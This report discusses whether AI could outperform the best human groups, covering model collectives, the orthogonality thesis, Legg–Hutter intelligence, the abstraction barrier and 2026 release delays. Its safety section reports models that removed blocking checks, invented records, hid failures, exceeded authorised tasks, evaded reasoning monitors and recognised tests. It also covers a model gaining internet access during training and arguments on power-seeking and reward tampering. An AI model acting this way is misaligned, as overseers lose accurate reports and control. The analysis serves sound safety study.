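| Recursive improvement | AI helps to develop better AI, which helps to develop better AI again | Needed to carry out whole research projects, less so to improve a single program |

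These pathways can overlap. For example, an agent collective might discover a training method that makes continual learning possible. Only the collectives clearly depend on better integration between systems. But Genewein and colleagues note that today's collectives gain mostly from working in parallel, because their specialisation is often superficial.

### Would many copies be enough?

The strongest argument that superiority needs no further advance in integration comes from the scaling pathway. Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person. They find it hard to argue that these systems together would not amount to superintelligence, even if no single one were more intelligent than a human.

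Human science supports this argument, because researchers achieve so much together even though they forget things, misunderstand each other and communicate slowly. If AI systems had all the abilities of human researchers and cooperated just as well, a larger and faster group of them should outperform the human one on most work that can easily be divided up. At 100 times human speed, each system could do 1,000 years of thinking in ten years, though faster thinking wouldn't speed up tests that depend on outside conditions, such as testing a heating system in winter.

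But this argument assumes systems that already have every ability of a capable person, including learning on the job. Even if such systems could become superior without better integration, AI might still need it to reach human level. A million copies of a system that cannot learn from its mistakes would all have that weakness.

Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so a group of them gains less from pooling answers than a varied group would. Genewein and colleagues call it an open question how much more a group of near-identical models can achieve by working together. When work is hard to divide, as with a novel, the copies can produce thousands of drafts but still need to recognise the best one.

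### Specialists instead of one general system

Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that researchers should aim for one general system. They propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills.

One argument for specialization is that a system with limited resources does better when it concentrates on fewer tasks. AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein shapes extremely well because its designers built it for that purpose. Training one model on several tasks can also make it worse at some of them, although it can help when the tasks have something in common. Proponents of this argument therefore recommend building the best specialists and combining them where necessary.

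They also cite the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that no learning method is best when performance is averaged over all possible problems. The theorem is weaker support than it seems, because "all possible problems" include countless random ones that nobody wants to solve. A general system could still be the best choice for the problems people care about, which share a lot of structure.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that the argument rests on a confusion between general intelligence and universal intelligence. In their view, human brains are general because they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides could be right about the brain, since they disagree mainly about whether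 "general" should refer to what the brain could learn in theory or in practice.

Specialisation would not remove the need for integration. A city that wants a new heating system could use one AI specialist to survey buildings, another to design pipes and a third to negotiate with suppliers, but someone would have to make sure that the pipes fit the buildings and the budget. If people do this, the city has tested a team of people and machines, and the team outperforming people would not show that the machines alone are superior. Using the specialists together would therefore require integration, even though each had surpassed people at its own task without it.

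### All human abilities in one machine

In *Human ≠ AGI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) considers the effect of combining all of AI's separate abilities in one system. Programs could already translate between hundreds of languages, win most games and write poetry, while a person can learn only a small share of such skills and cannot copy them from someone else. He concludes that such a system would on average outperform any individual, "but perhaps not humanity as a whole".

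His average covers all possible kinds of problem, including many that people have never tried to solve. The machine could therefore score a higher average than a person while failing at much of that person's job.

Yampolskiy argues that AGI and superintelligence are the same because he defines AGI as a system that can learn anything learnable. Under that definition, a system with a missing ability would not be AGI. But being able to learn everything does not guarantee that a system will outperform the best groups of people, who may finish a project while the system is still learning how to do it.

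His distinction between any individual and humanity as a whole is more useful. A machine with the skills of a translator, an engineer and a lawyer has a broader range than any one of them, but no broader than a group that includes all three. To outperform that group, it must do at least some of the work better or faster, or lose less information between steps.

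## Would superiority require advances in safety?

A machine could probably outperform the best groups of people without being safe, because high ability does not guarantee good goals. But a machine that exceeds its instructions or hides its failures would do worse than a good organisation at many practical tasks. In 2026, such behaviour kept one new model from release. Safety here means that a system stays within its permissions, reports its work honestly and does not cause serious harm. Researchers also use the term alignment, which means the degree to which a system acts as people intend.

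As with integration, people might need advances in safety to build a superior machine, to make it meet the definition, or to use it.

### Could someone build an unsafe superintelligence?

Bostrom argued in 2012 that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, a claim he called the orthogonality thesis. For example, a machine might design better heating systems than anyone else while its only final goal is to sell as many boilers as possible. If Bostrom is right, developers cannot assume that a machine will become benevolent as it becomes more capable.

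The thesis takes intelligence to be, roughly, skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. Even if there are objective moral truths and a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover them, it might not act on them, just as a tenant can know that he ought to report a leak and still not bother. The thesis concerns only what is possible, so it does not show that an unsafe superintelligence is likely, but the possibility is enough to refute the claim that a superintelligence must be safe.

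Orthogonality would matter less if AI could not get past human level. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume that no fundamental obstacle limits current methods, broadly understood, to human-level ability, though one may exist that nobody has noticed. They support this assumption with AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures far better than any person can. They add that merely automating what people can already do, and running it faster and on a much larger scale, could produce results beyond human reach.

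Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that even a system that only imitates human goals and ways of thinking could surpass people, because many copies could run in parallel and exchange information very quickly. If so, today's language models, which learn largely from human writing, are not necessarily limited to the level of the writers.

Imitating many people at once can also remove some of their mistakes, as majority voting does. If five equally good heating engineers are usually right and make independent mistakes, a model that learns to give the majority's diagnosis will be right more often than any of them. But the engineers would do just as well by voting, so this kind of imitation doesn't beat the group. To do that, the model would need an advantage such as speed, or would have to learn from whether the radiators get warm.

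Developers might still need safety research to build a superintelligence, because they must be able to tell which of a model's outputs are good. A computer can check a program, but people have to judge a housing policy, and a model that learns from their approval may get better at impressing them without writing better policies. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to become harder as a system's abilities move further beyond its overseer's, so they propose "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people supervise, as a safety measure. Developers might need the same technique to improve a model at work that only people can grade. Such work is a large part of what the definitions of superintelligence cover.

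Dishonest reports could also slow progress if AI does much of the research that leads to better AI. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company released in November 2026. It is OpenAI's first public model to reach the "High" level on the company's scale for the ability to improve AI. The dangers OpenAI prepares for include models that alter test results or mislead researchers about experiments. A laboratory could waste months building on such results. But it could repeat the most important experiments, and human science has advanced despite occasional fraud, so dishonesty seems more likely to slow development than to stop it.

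AI itself might do some of the necessary safety research. In one study, AI agents' methods for correcting faulty models outperformed ideas that researchers had been unable to test.

### Is unreliable work still superior work?

The definitions of superintelligence do not mention safety, but most cover practical work, which comes with limits. For example, a city that orders a new heating system expects the contractor to stay within budget, enter only the flats it has permission to enter, and report which radiators still don't work.

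Some recent models fail at this part of the job. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes audits in which models removed checks that blocked their progress, or invented records to replace missing ones without telling the user. An engineering firm that did either would not have completed the job properly, even if the pipes it installed worked well.

An invented example shows how much honest reporting can matter. A landlord orders 100 heating repairs from a firm and 100 similar ones from a machine. The firm completes 92 and reports its 8 failures. The machine completes 96 but reports all 100 as finished. Fixing a known failure costs €200, while each hidden failure eventually causes €5,000 of water damage. The landlord could also inspect every repair, at €100 each.

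| | Repairs completed | Failures reported | Cost of failures and inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 92 | 8 of 8 | €1,600 |
| Machine | 96 | 0 of 4 | €20,000 |
| Machine, with every repair inspected | 96 | 0 of 4 | €10,800 |
| Machine that reports honestly | 96 | 4 of 4 | €800 |

The machine beats the firm by 96 to 92 if the task is only to repair the heating, but the firm does much better if the task includes telling the landlord what still needs fixing. The machine could overtake the firm on this broader task by reporting honestly, without getting any better at repairs.

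*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. But according to the safety report that thezvi quotes, the newer model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it described its work, a difference that a benchmark scoring only finished work would miss. The two models performed similarly on most other alignment tests.

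The same trait can make a system both more useful and less safe. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra, a model OpenAI tested in 2026, had become less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up when a task got hard. But OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. A system that asked permission before every step would not be much use. Good organisations know when to ask, and a machine that has to outperform them would need to judge this at least as well.

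The machine would not need to be perfect, because human organisations also hide mistakes and exceed their authority. Examiners would compare it with the best of these organisations, so they would have to measure how often each does these things.

A machine that ignores its instructions could still be very good at pursuing its own goals. Bengio and colleagues argue that many different goals would lead a system to protect itself and seek power, because both help with almost any plan. They also describe reward tampering, in which a system takes control of the mechanism that rewards it during training. Such a machine might be useless for repairing heating but better than any organisation at keeping control of its reward. If it outwitted every government that tried to switch it off, inaccurate progress reports would be a strange reason to deny that it was superintelligent.

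Whether safety is part of superiority depends on whether a definition measures what a machine *can* do or how well it does the work people give it. Bostrom's phrase "much smarter than the best human brains" describes ability, so his definition could include a machine that used its intelligence only for itself. A definition based on assigned work would exclude that machine. Ability is harder to test, though, because a machine that deliberately does a task badly gets the same score as one that cannot do it.

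### How safety problems delayed models in 2026

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* that the model was expected to be a major improvement, especially at handling tasks without human help. On 28 September, the company said it had shelved the release. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

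GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November. If it replaced the shelved GPT-6.1, users waited two to seven weeks longer than planned for an upgrade, depending on when in October OpenAI had meant to release GPT-6.1.

In some tests, the newer model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. thezvi argues that similar alignment scores therefore indicate that alignment has worsened, since the tests are probably becoming more misleading. OpenAI's own research gives some reason to keep using such tests, because models that did better on one of them also tended to behave better in real use.

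OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with more monitoring and tighter limits on who could use its riskiest abilities. Shah and colleagues similarly recommend training a model to have the right goals while also restricting and monitoring it as a company would an untrusted employee. The safety advances people need before they can use a superior machine might therefore be partly in the machine and partly in the controls around it.

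Safety problems also interrupted training. On 20 September, a different OpenAI model that was meant to work offline gained limited internet access during training. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models and had AI agents search its defences for weaknesses. It fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this.

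On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay its next flagship model. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, would start in January instead of November. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he said that no safety incident had caused the delay. The company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and safety before training the next generation. It moved dozens of engineers from improving the models' abilities to safety and related work, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. Smaller research projects continued, so Anthropic expected to make up some of the lost time.

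Technically, OpenAI could have kept training in September, and Anthropic could have started in November. Both delayed because they had chosen to make safety a requirement for building. OpenAI, for example, uses signs of misbehaviour during training to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run.

Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that by early December many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely. The article does not give the employees' evidence or number.

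### Could developers slow down together?

Genewein and colleagues examine frictions that could slow or halt progress from human-level AI to superintelligence. A shortage of good training data, for example, would affect every developer that relied on it. If people deliberately held back AI's abilities until safety caught up, the slowdown would affect only the developers who agreed to it or whom a government could compel.

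Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development on 12 September. In his November essay, Amodei proposed a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve the next one. If each generation helps build its successor, this rule would add at least two months to every round and give people time to find faults before they spread.

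Altman and Brockman of OpenAI responded by proposing to limit how much smarter than humans a superintelligence may become. The limit would rise in stages, and a company would have to prove its safeguards were good enough for each stage before moving on. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a Chinese version of the outlet's article, the first check would be whether people can see and understand what the model is doing.

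OpenAI wants to track a model's intelligence by its perplexity, which measures how well it predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, acknowledges that laboratories calculate the figure differently. One possible reason is that they divide up the text differently. If two models give a passage the same overall probability, but the first splits it into 100 pieces and the second into 150, a perplexity of 8 for the first becomes 8^(100/150), or 4, for the second. The second model looks much better although it predicts the passage equally well. Even a consistent figure would not show how the model compares with a person at negotiating, or with a large firm at designing an aircraft.

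Competition makes any voluntary limit hard to keep. A laboratory ten weeks ahead of its nearest rival can wait six weeks and stay in front, but one with a four-week lead would fall two weeks behind. Shah and colleagues warn that such pressure could lead to a "race to the bottom on safety" and call for common standards. But an agreement between competitors could be illegal, because a court might treat it as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful.

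Others in the industry and in government oppose a slowdown or the rules that would enforce it. Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, does not think the industry needs to slow down. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. He argues that big laboratories can absorb the fixed cost of audits but developers of small custom models cannot.

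Some commercial pressure favours slowing down. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news outlet Semafor, thinks a slowdown would suit the laboratories, because each more capable model costs much more to build and investors want a path to profit. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day Amodei announced the delay. This is only weak evidence that investors approved, since on the same day a broker recommended the shares and MSCI added the company to its stock index.

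Ya Libnan reported that eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slower pace, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. As long as waiting is voluntary, a capable developer could refuse and build an unsafe superintelligence while others are still working on safeguards.

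## Would superiority require a scientific understanding of intelligence?

Developers could probably build a machine that outperforms the best groups of people without a scientific theory of intelligence, since they built today's models without one. They would need more understanding to predict what such a machine can do, or to certify its abilities on untested tasks. A mathematical theory of intelligence exists, but nobody can calculate its central measure exactly, and it has had little influence on how companies build AI.

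### A formula for intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) set out to measure the intelligence of any system, from a dog to a computer program. They decided against a scale like IQ, which compares each person with a larger group, because some machines may be many orders of magnitude better than others and new machines would keep changing the average.

Examiners test an agent in environments ranging from simple games to simulated worlds. The agent acts, and the environment responds with observations and rewards. Rewards let examiners set a goal without explaining it, as food does for animal trainers. But if the agent fails, examiners can't easily tell whether it was unable to do the task or never worked out what the task was. The ARC-AGI-3 games have the same problem, because players have to discover the goal for themselves.

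The Legg–Hutter score of an agent *π* is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

The sum (Σ) runs over every environment *μ* that a computer program could simulate. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

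A toy version has only three environments. Every day, the agent decides whether to press a button, and it loses points if it presses on a day when the button doesn't pay. (The complexities and rewards are invented, and real programs would be much longer.)

| When the button pays | Complexity | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
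| Even-numbered days | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Prime-numbered days | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Agent A scores 0.9/4 + 0.5/8 + 0.2/32, or about 0.294, and agent B scores about 0.269. B has the higher unweighted average, but A scores higher here because the simplest environment counts eight times as much as the most complex one.

Legg and Hutter base these weights on Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They point out that some human intelligence tests reward the same preference. In Raven's matrices, for example, the right answer continues the simplest pattern that explains the shapes shown. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by the quality of decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. One stuck valve is a simpler explanation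 for a cold flat than two separate faults, but a landlord who always acts on the simpler explanation will sometimes leave his tenant without heating.

### The best possible agent

Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has the highest possible Legg–Hutter score. It starts by treating every computable environment as a possible description of the world and giving simpler ones a higher probability. In the toy version, it would give the three environments probabilities of 62%, 31% and 8%, in proportion to their weights.

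Suppose AIXI presses the button on the first day and gets nothing. This rules out the first environment and leaves an 80% probability that the button gives rewards on even-numbered days and a 20% probability that it does so on prime-numbered days. Pressing on day 2 would be rewarded in either case, so AIXI would learn nothing from it. Day 3 can distinguish the two, because 3 is prime but not even. AIXI compares plans by their expected total reward, so it will press on day 3 if the knowledge is worth the risk of losing points. If it gets a reward, it presses only on prime-numbered days from then on.

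A program that pressed only on primes from the start would do better than AIXI in the third environment. AIXI is optimal only on the weighted average across environments.

Nobody can compute AIXI or the score exactly. Finding an environment's complexity requires knowing what every shorter program does, which the halting problem makes impossible in general. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that this makes it hard to turn the score into a practical test. Researchers have designed algorithms that come closer to AIXI with more computing power, but according to Genewein and colleagues, the simplest versions need very rapidly increasing computing power to keep improving steadily.

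The ranking also depends on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language used to measure each program's length. Suppose another language has a built-in command for prime numbers, so that the third environment takes only 2 bits and the other two take 4 bits each. Agent A then scores 0.138 and agent B 0.331, which puts B far ahead although neither agent has changed.

The choice of language can greatly change an environment's weight. Theorists often treat it as unimportant because a program of fixed length can translate one language into another, so the complexities in two languages differ by at most a constant. But that constant is in the exponent, so a 100-bit translation program allows the weight to change by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Someone could even design a language in which a single bit stands for a game of chess against a particular opponent. That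 game would have a weight of 1/2, so a chess program that always won it and failed at everything else would score 0.5. An agent that always lost it could score no higher, however good it was at everything else.

### Can one scale measure jagged abilities?

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, base their continuum of intelligence on this score. They say the score would rise smoothly with computing power if the algorithms were ideal, but they expect real systems to have jagged profiles.

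A weighted average can place any jagged system on one scale, but like the ten-domain AGI Score, it can hide large differences. In the first language, the scores of agents A and B differ by only 0.025, even though A is much better in the simplest environment and B does five times as well in the most complex one.

A machine that outperformed a human group in every environment would score higher in any language. Definitions that require superiority at virtually all tasks come close to this condition, so the scale suits a superintelligence better than it suits a system near human level with uneven abilities. But even a few exceptions could reverse the ranking if the language gave them enough weight.

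The environments that the formula favors also differ from the tasks people care about. A faithful simulation of a city's heating system might need a program of millions of bits, so its weight would be almost zero. Researchers could limit the score to tasks of human interest, but Genewein and colleagues warn that a strict limit would invalidate many of the guarantees about AIXI. Researchers would also have to decide how much each task matters, as they already must when they define superintelligence by human work.

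### Building a machine without a theory

The definitions of superintelligence do not require anyone to understand the machine. But they cover nearly all intellectual work, including research on intelligence, so a superintelligence would have to be better than people at developing a scientific theory of intelligence. People might therefore get the theory from the machine after building it.

The history of AI gives some support to the idea that machines could surpass human intelligence before anyone understands it scientifically. "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, argues that general methods of search and learning have repeatedly beaten programs based on human knowledge of a subject, because they make better use of growing computing power. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying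 human games.

Genewein and colleagues accept that scale has driven recent progress, but warn that adding computing power to a brute-force search fails for almost every realistic problem, including chess. A chess program becomes strong when it can dismiss most bad moves without examining them. AI therefore still needs new ideas, but developers can find them by experiment. They don't need a theory of intelligence to see that a program wins more games.

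Researchers also found scaling laws by experiment. These formulas describe how a model's performance improves with its size, its training data and the computing power that developers use. A typical one is

prediction error = *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

where *C* is computing power, and researchers choose *a* and *b* to fit the results of earlier models. If *b* is 0.05, ten times as much computing power reduces the error by about 11%, and halving the error takes about a million times as much. A company can use this formula to plan a larger model without knowing why it holds.

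Scaling laws have often predicted the performance of larger models in the same family very well, but they have failed in other settings. Developers also had to correct how they use computing power after Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, outperformed larger models trained on too little data.

Other technologies have preceded the science that explains them. Engineers were using steam engines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot published his theory of their efficiency in 1824, and human intelligence evolved without anyone understanding how it worked. But physicists had to understand nuclear fission before anyone could build an atomic bomb, because without that knowledge nobody would have had a reason to spend years purifying uranium.

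So far, developers have improved AI without a scientific theory of intelligence, because they can try an idea and measure whether it helps. This could change if experiments became too expensive, or if nobody could tell which of two models was better. A theory might then be essential for deciding what to try and how to measure the results.

Genewein and colleagues concede that the theory behind AIXI has not been the main driver of modern AI, and that someone may build a practical superintelligence before its foundations are complete. They think the theory offers some support for current methods, because training a model to predict huge amounts of text roughly approximates the ideal predictor inside AIXI, but they call the arguments incomplete and inconclusive.

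### The abstraction barrier

Progress by experiment might also stall because today's models learn mainly from concepts that people have already formed. Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of Genewein's, calls this possible limit the "abstraction barrier". He argues that computation alone cannot discover basic new concepts, because an agent with experiences must connect its symbols to the physical world. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) summarises his argument as a claim that computational systems often presuppose the abstractions people say they generate. For example, a program that controls a heating system can calculate with temperatures only because someone had already defined temperature and built a thermometer.

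If Lerchner is right, a model could work faster and remember far more than any scientist, yet never go beyond the concepts in its training data. It would not outperform the best human groups at any research that needs new concepts.

Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models lack a mechanism for abduction, the invention of a new explanation. He accepts that they are good at induction (finding patterns in data) and are rapidly mastering deduction (drawing conclusions from given rules). According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he concedes that a model can choose the best of several known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease, but he thinks it cannot invent a cause that nobody has yet put into words.

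Zahavy's main example is Einstein's discovery of general relativity. Models usually learn from the gap between their predictions and reality, but Newton's theory had almost no such gap. The exception was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to an undiscovered planet. Zahavy thinks an AI would also have proposed a new planet and kept Newton's physics. Einstein instead imagined a physicist in an accelerating lift, who would feel exactly what he would feel under gravity. Zahavy concedes that a model could probably derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's starting assumptions.

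However, Einstein also faced a problem that didn't depend on new measurements. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, but special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, allows no influence to travel faster than light. A system that looked for contradictions between accepted theories could have noticed this conflict, though it would have had to invent a solution.

AlphaZero is evidence against the strongest version of the barrier. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) reports that Schut and colleagues (2023) found chess concepts in AlphaZero that were new to people, and developed a way to teach them to grandmasters. A program therefore formed useful concepts without human experience. Lerchner could reply that people had already turned chess into symbols by defining the pieces and rules, which nobody has done for an unexplored part of nature.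 AlphaZero also learned by playing, so its success doesn't show that a model could do the same by reading.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) uses statistics to study how training data limits discovery. By definition, a discovery is missing from the training data, and the Good–Turing method uses the number of items that appear only once to estimate how much is missing. If 20 of a heating firm's 100 repair records each describe a fault found in no other record, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next repair will involve a fault the firm has never recorded. The paper places scientific discoveries on a small frontier of conjectures just beyond existing knowledge, but finds that this frontier also contains false claims. On this account, a model can go beyond its data, but someone has to separate its discoveries from its mistakes.

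### Models trained on old texts

Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier with a thought experiment in which developers train a model on as much text as today's models receive, but with only the scientific knowledge available before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

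A model trained only on text from before Newton probably could not come up with general relativity, but no person of that time could have done so either. Newton published his theory of gravity in 1687, and general relativity followed 228 years later, after the work of many scientists with increasingly good instruments. A fairer test of whether machines are worse than people at forming concepts would let many copies of the model run experiments and build on each other's results. There is also not nearly enough text from before Newton to train such a model.

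Demis Hassabis has suggested a test that requires a shorter leap. A model with knowledge only up to 1911 would have to discover general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) describes the Machina Mirabilis project as a recent attempt at such a test. The project's model, GPT-1900, first learned from 22 billion tokens (short pieces of text) written before 1900. It was then trained further on physics texts and on contradictions, according to the model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*. The model has only 3.3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so a failure to discover relativity might reflect its size and would be weak evidence for the barrier.

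A larger model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, propose testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter or Turing's theoretical computer. In their first experiments, which were easier, they gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked them to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem.

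The models solved a few of the problems, although their training texts predate digital computers. In one case, talkie saw a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and wrote the decoding function. It only had to change a plus sign to a minus, but Levine and colleagues think this suggests it understood the idea of an inverse. Every correct program was either a single line or a small change to an example. The models did far worse than similar ones trained on the modern web, though they improved slowly with size. The results show that a model can apply an unfamiliar concept after seeing examples, but inventing the concept would be much harder.

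Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is also difficult. Levine and colleagues found that their model, talkie, had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. They also used modern Claude models to train it to hold conversations. A model that had learned a few facts about relativity in either way could appear to discover the theory on its own.

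*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 to test whether text from after a model's cutoff date has leaked into its training data. A model that can answer questions about later events has probably been trained on such text. Events after the cutoff were generally more surprising to the historical models than earlier ones, which suggests that the cutoffs work at least in part. Researchers cannot avoid the problem by telling a modern model to forget what came later, because this does not reliably remove the knowledge, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026).

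Researchers can avoid historical leaks by inventing a world whose laws aren't in any book. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, gives AI agents simulated worlds with hidden rules to discover. In early runs, some agents tried to read the records of previous attempts instead of working out the rules. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* suggests that physics itself might be the obstacle if a system could find simple laws in invented worlds and rediscover old theories without leaks, but still produced no comparable theory of the real world. The remaining theories might be too complex, or impossible to test.

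A new theory that physicists accepted would be more direct evidence. On 25 November 2026, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page preprint on quantum gravity, written with extensive help from GPT-6 Astra and using about 400 million tokens. He claims to get finite answers from calculations that normally give infinite ones. *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (IO+, 2026) reports that the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed out problems introduced by the AI, and that the mathematician Peter Woit called the work a "publicity stunt". Even if the theory is correct, it may be hard to tell whether its new concepts came from Chandrasekaran or the model.

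### Could a group of AI systems pass the barrier?

Genewein and colleagues suggest that the barrier might limit each AI system to roughly human level but still allow a large collective of them to become superintelligent. Human science as a whole introduces basic new concepts, even though most scientists never do.

Running more copies of a system can help only if each copy has some chance of forming the necessary concept. If those chances are independent, even tiny ones, a large enough group will probably include a copy that succeeds, though the others must still recognise the concept as useful.

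A collective that could not form new concepts might still outperform people at most work, including engineering and much of science, where known concepts are enough. But it would not meet the stricter definitions of superintelligence if fields of human researchers could still make discoveries it could not.

A collective would also have to test its new concepts against the physical world, where experiments take time no matter how many systems the collective contains. Genewein and colleagues think developers may need systems that form concepts directly from sensor data and test them by acting in the world. Developers might find out how to build such systems by experimenting, so the barrier, even if real, would not prove that they first need a complete theory of intelligence.

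### Predicting and certifying a machine's abilities

Carnot's theory set an upper limit on the efficiency of any heat engine. Engineers could not have learned that limit by building one engine after another. AIXI sets an upper limit on intelligence, but it has little practical use. Genewein and colleagues write that nobody can yet say whether a superintelligence could cure all kinds of diseases or unify general relativity and quantum mechanics.

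Proven limits on computation are not much more informative. Perfect chess, for example, would require a search too large for any computer, yet programs that use good approximations already play far better than people. For many problems, the only way to find out how good an approximation can be is to build and run it. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect researchers to predict AI abilities mainly from experiments, supported by theory.

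Theory can still help researchers design tests. Genewein and colleagues cite SuperARC, which generates tasks at different levels of Kolmogorov complexity. Examiners could keep making the tasks harder after machines had overtaken people, without inventing each one by hand. They would still have to show that success at these tasks is evidence of the ability to design an aircraft or treat a disease.

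Certification also requires confidence in cases that nobody has tested. A machine that wins 29 contests in a row will probably win similar ones, but its method may fail when conditions change. Suppose a machine uses a boiler's age to diagnose faults, and does well in a test because every faulty boiler there happens to be old. It would then miss a fault in a new boiler. Engineers who could see that the machine relied on age would discover the problem earlier.

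Interpretability research tries to provide this kind of knowledge by studying what happens inside a model. Reading a model's written reasoning is easier but less reliable, because models such as GPT-6.2 Astra can sometimes evade monitors that read their reasoning.

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* argues that people will need new words for the concepts they find inside models, because familiar words can mislead. Researchers tend to look for exciting, human-like properties, and may label an internal pattern "safety" even though it differs from what people mean by the word. In the heating example, engineers might call a pattern "broken valve" when it responds to all old boilers, whether or not their valves are broken. They could test the label by showing the machine new boilers with broken valves and old boilers with working ones.

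This kind of understanding is more limited than a general theory of intelligence, but it may be enough to certify a particular machine for a particular job. It is harder to get when the machine's concepts are further from human ones. The work with AlphaZero suggests that people can learn some of these concepts, but grandmasters can test a new idea in a game within hours. Economists who learned one from a machine might have to wait years to see whether a policy based on it worked.

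## What do forecasts say about the two thresholds and the time between them?

Published forecasts put human-level AI anywhere between the present and the end of the century. Much of this spread comes from wording, because forecasters who seem to be answering the same question are often predicting different events. Fewer forecasters give a date for superintelligence, and none of the main forecasting questions covers when AI will outperform the best groups of people. Estimates of the time between the two thresholds range from months to decades, depending largely on how much forecasters expect AI to speed up its own development.

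### Two dates from one survey

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A system that only matched people at every task would not qualify, so the term does not mean human-level AI, despite the similar name.

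In the latest round, from December 2024, the researchers' combined forecast gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2042. That date had been 2061 in the first round and 2047 in the 2023 round, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

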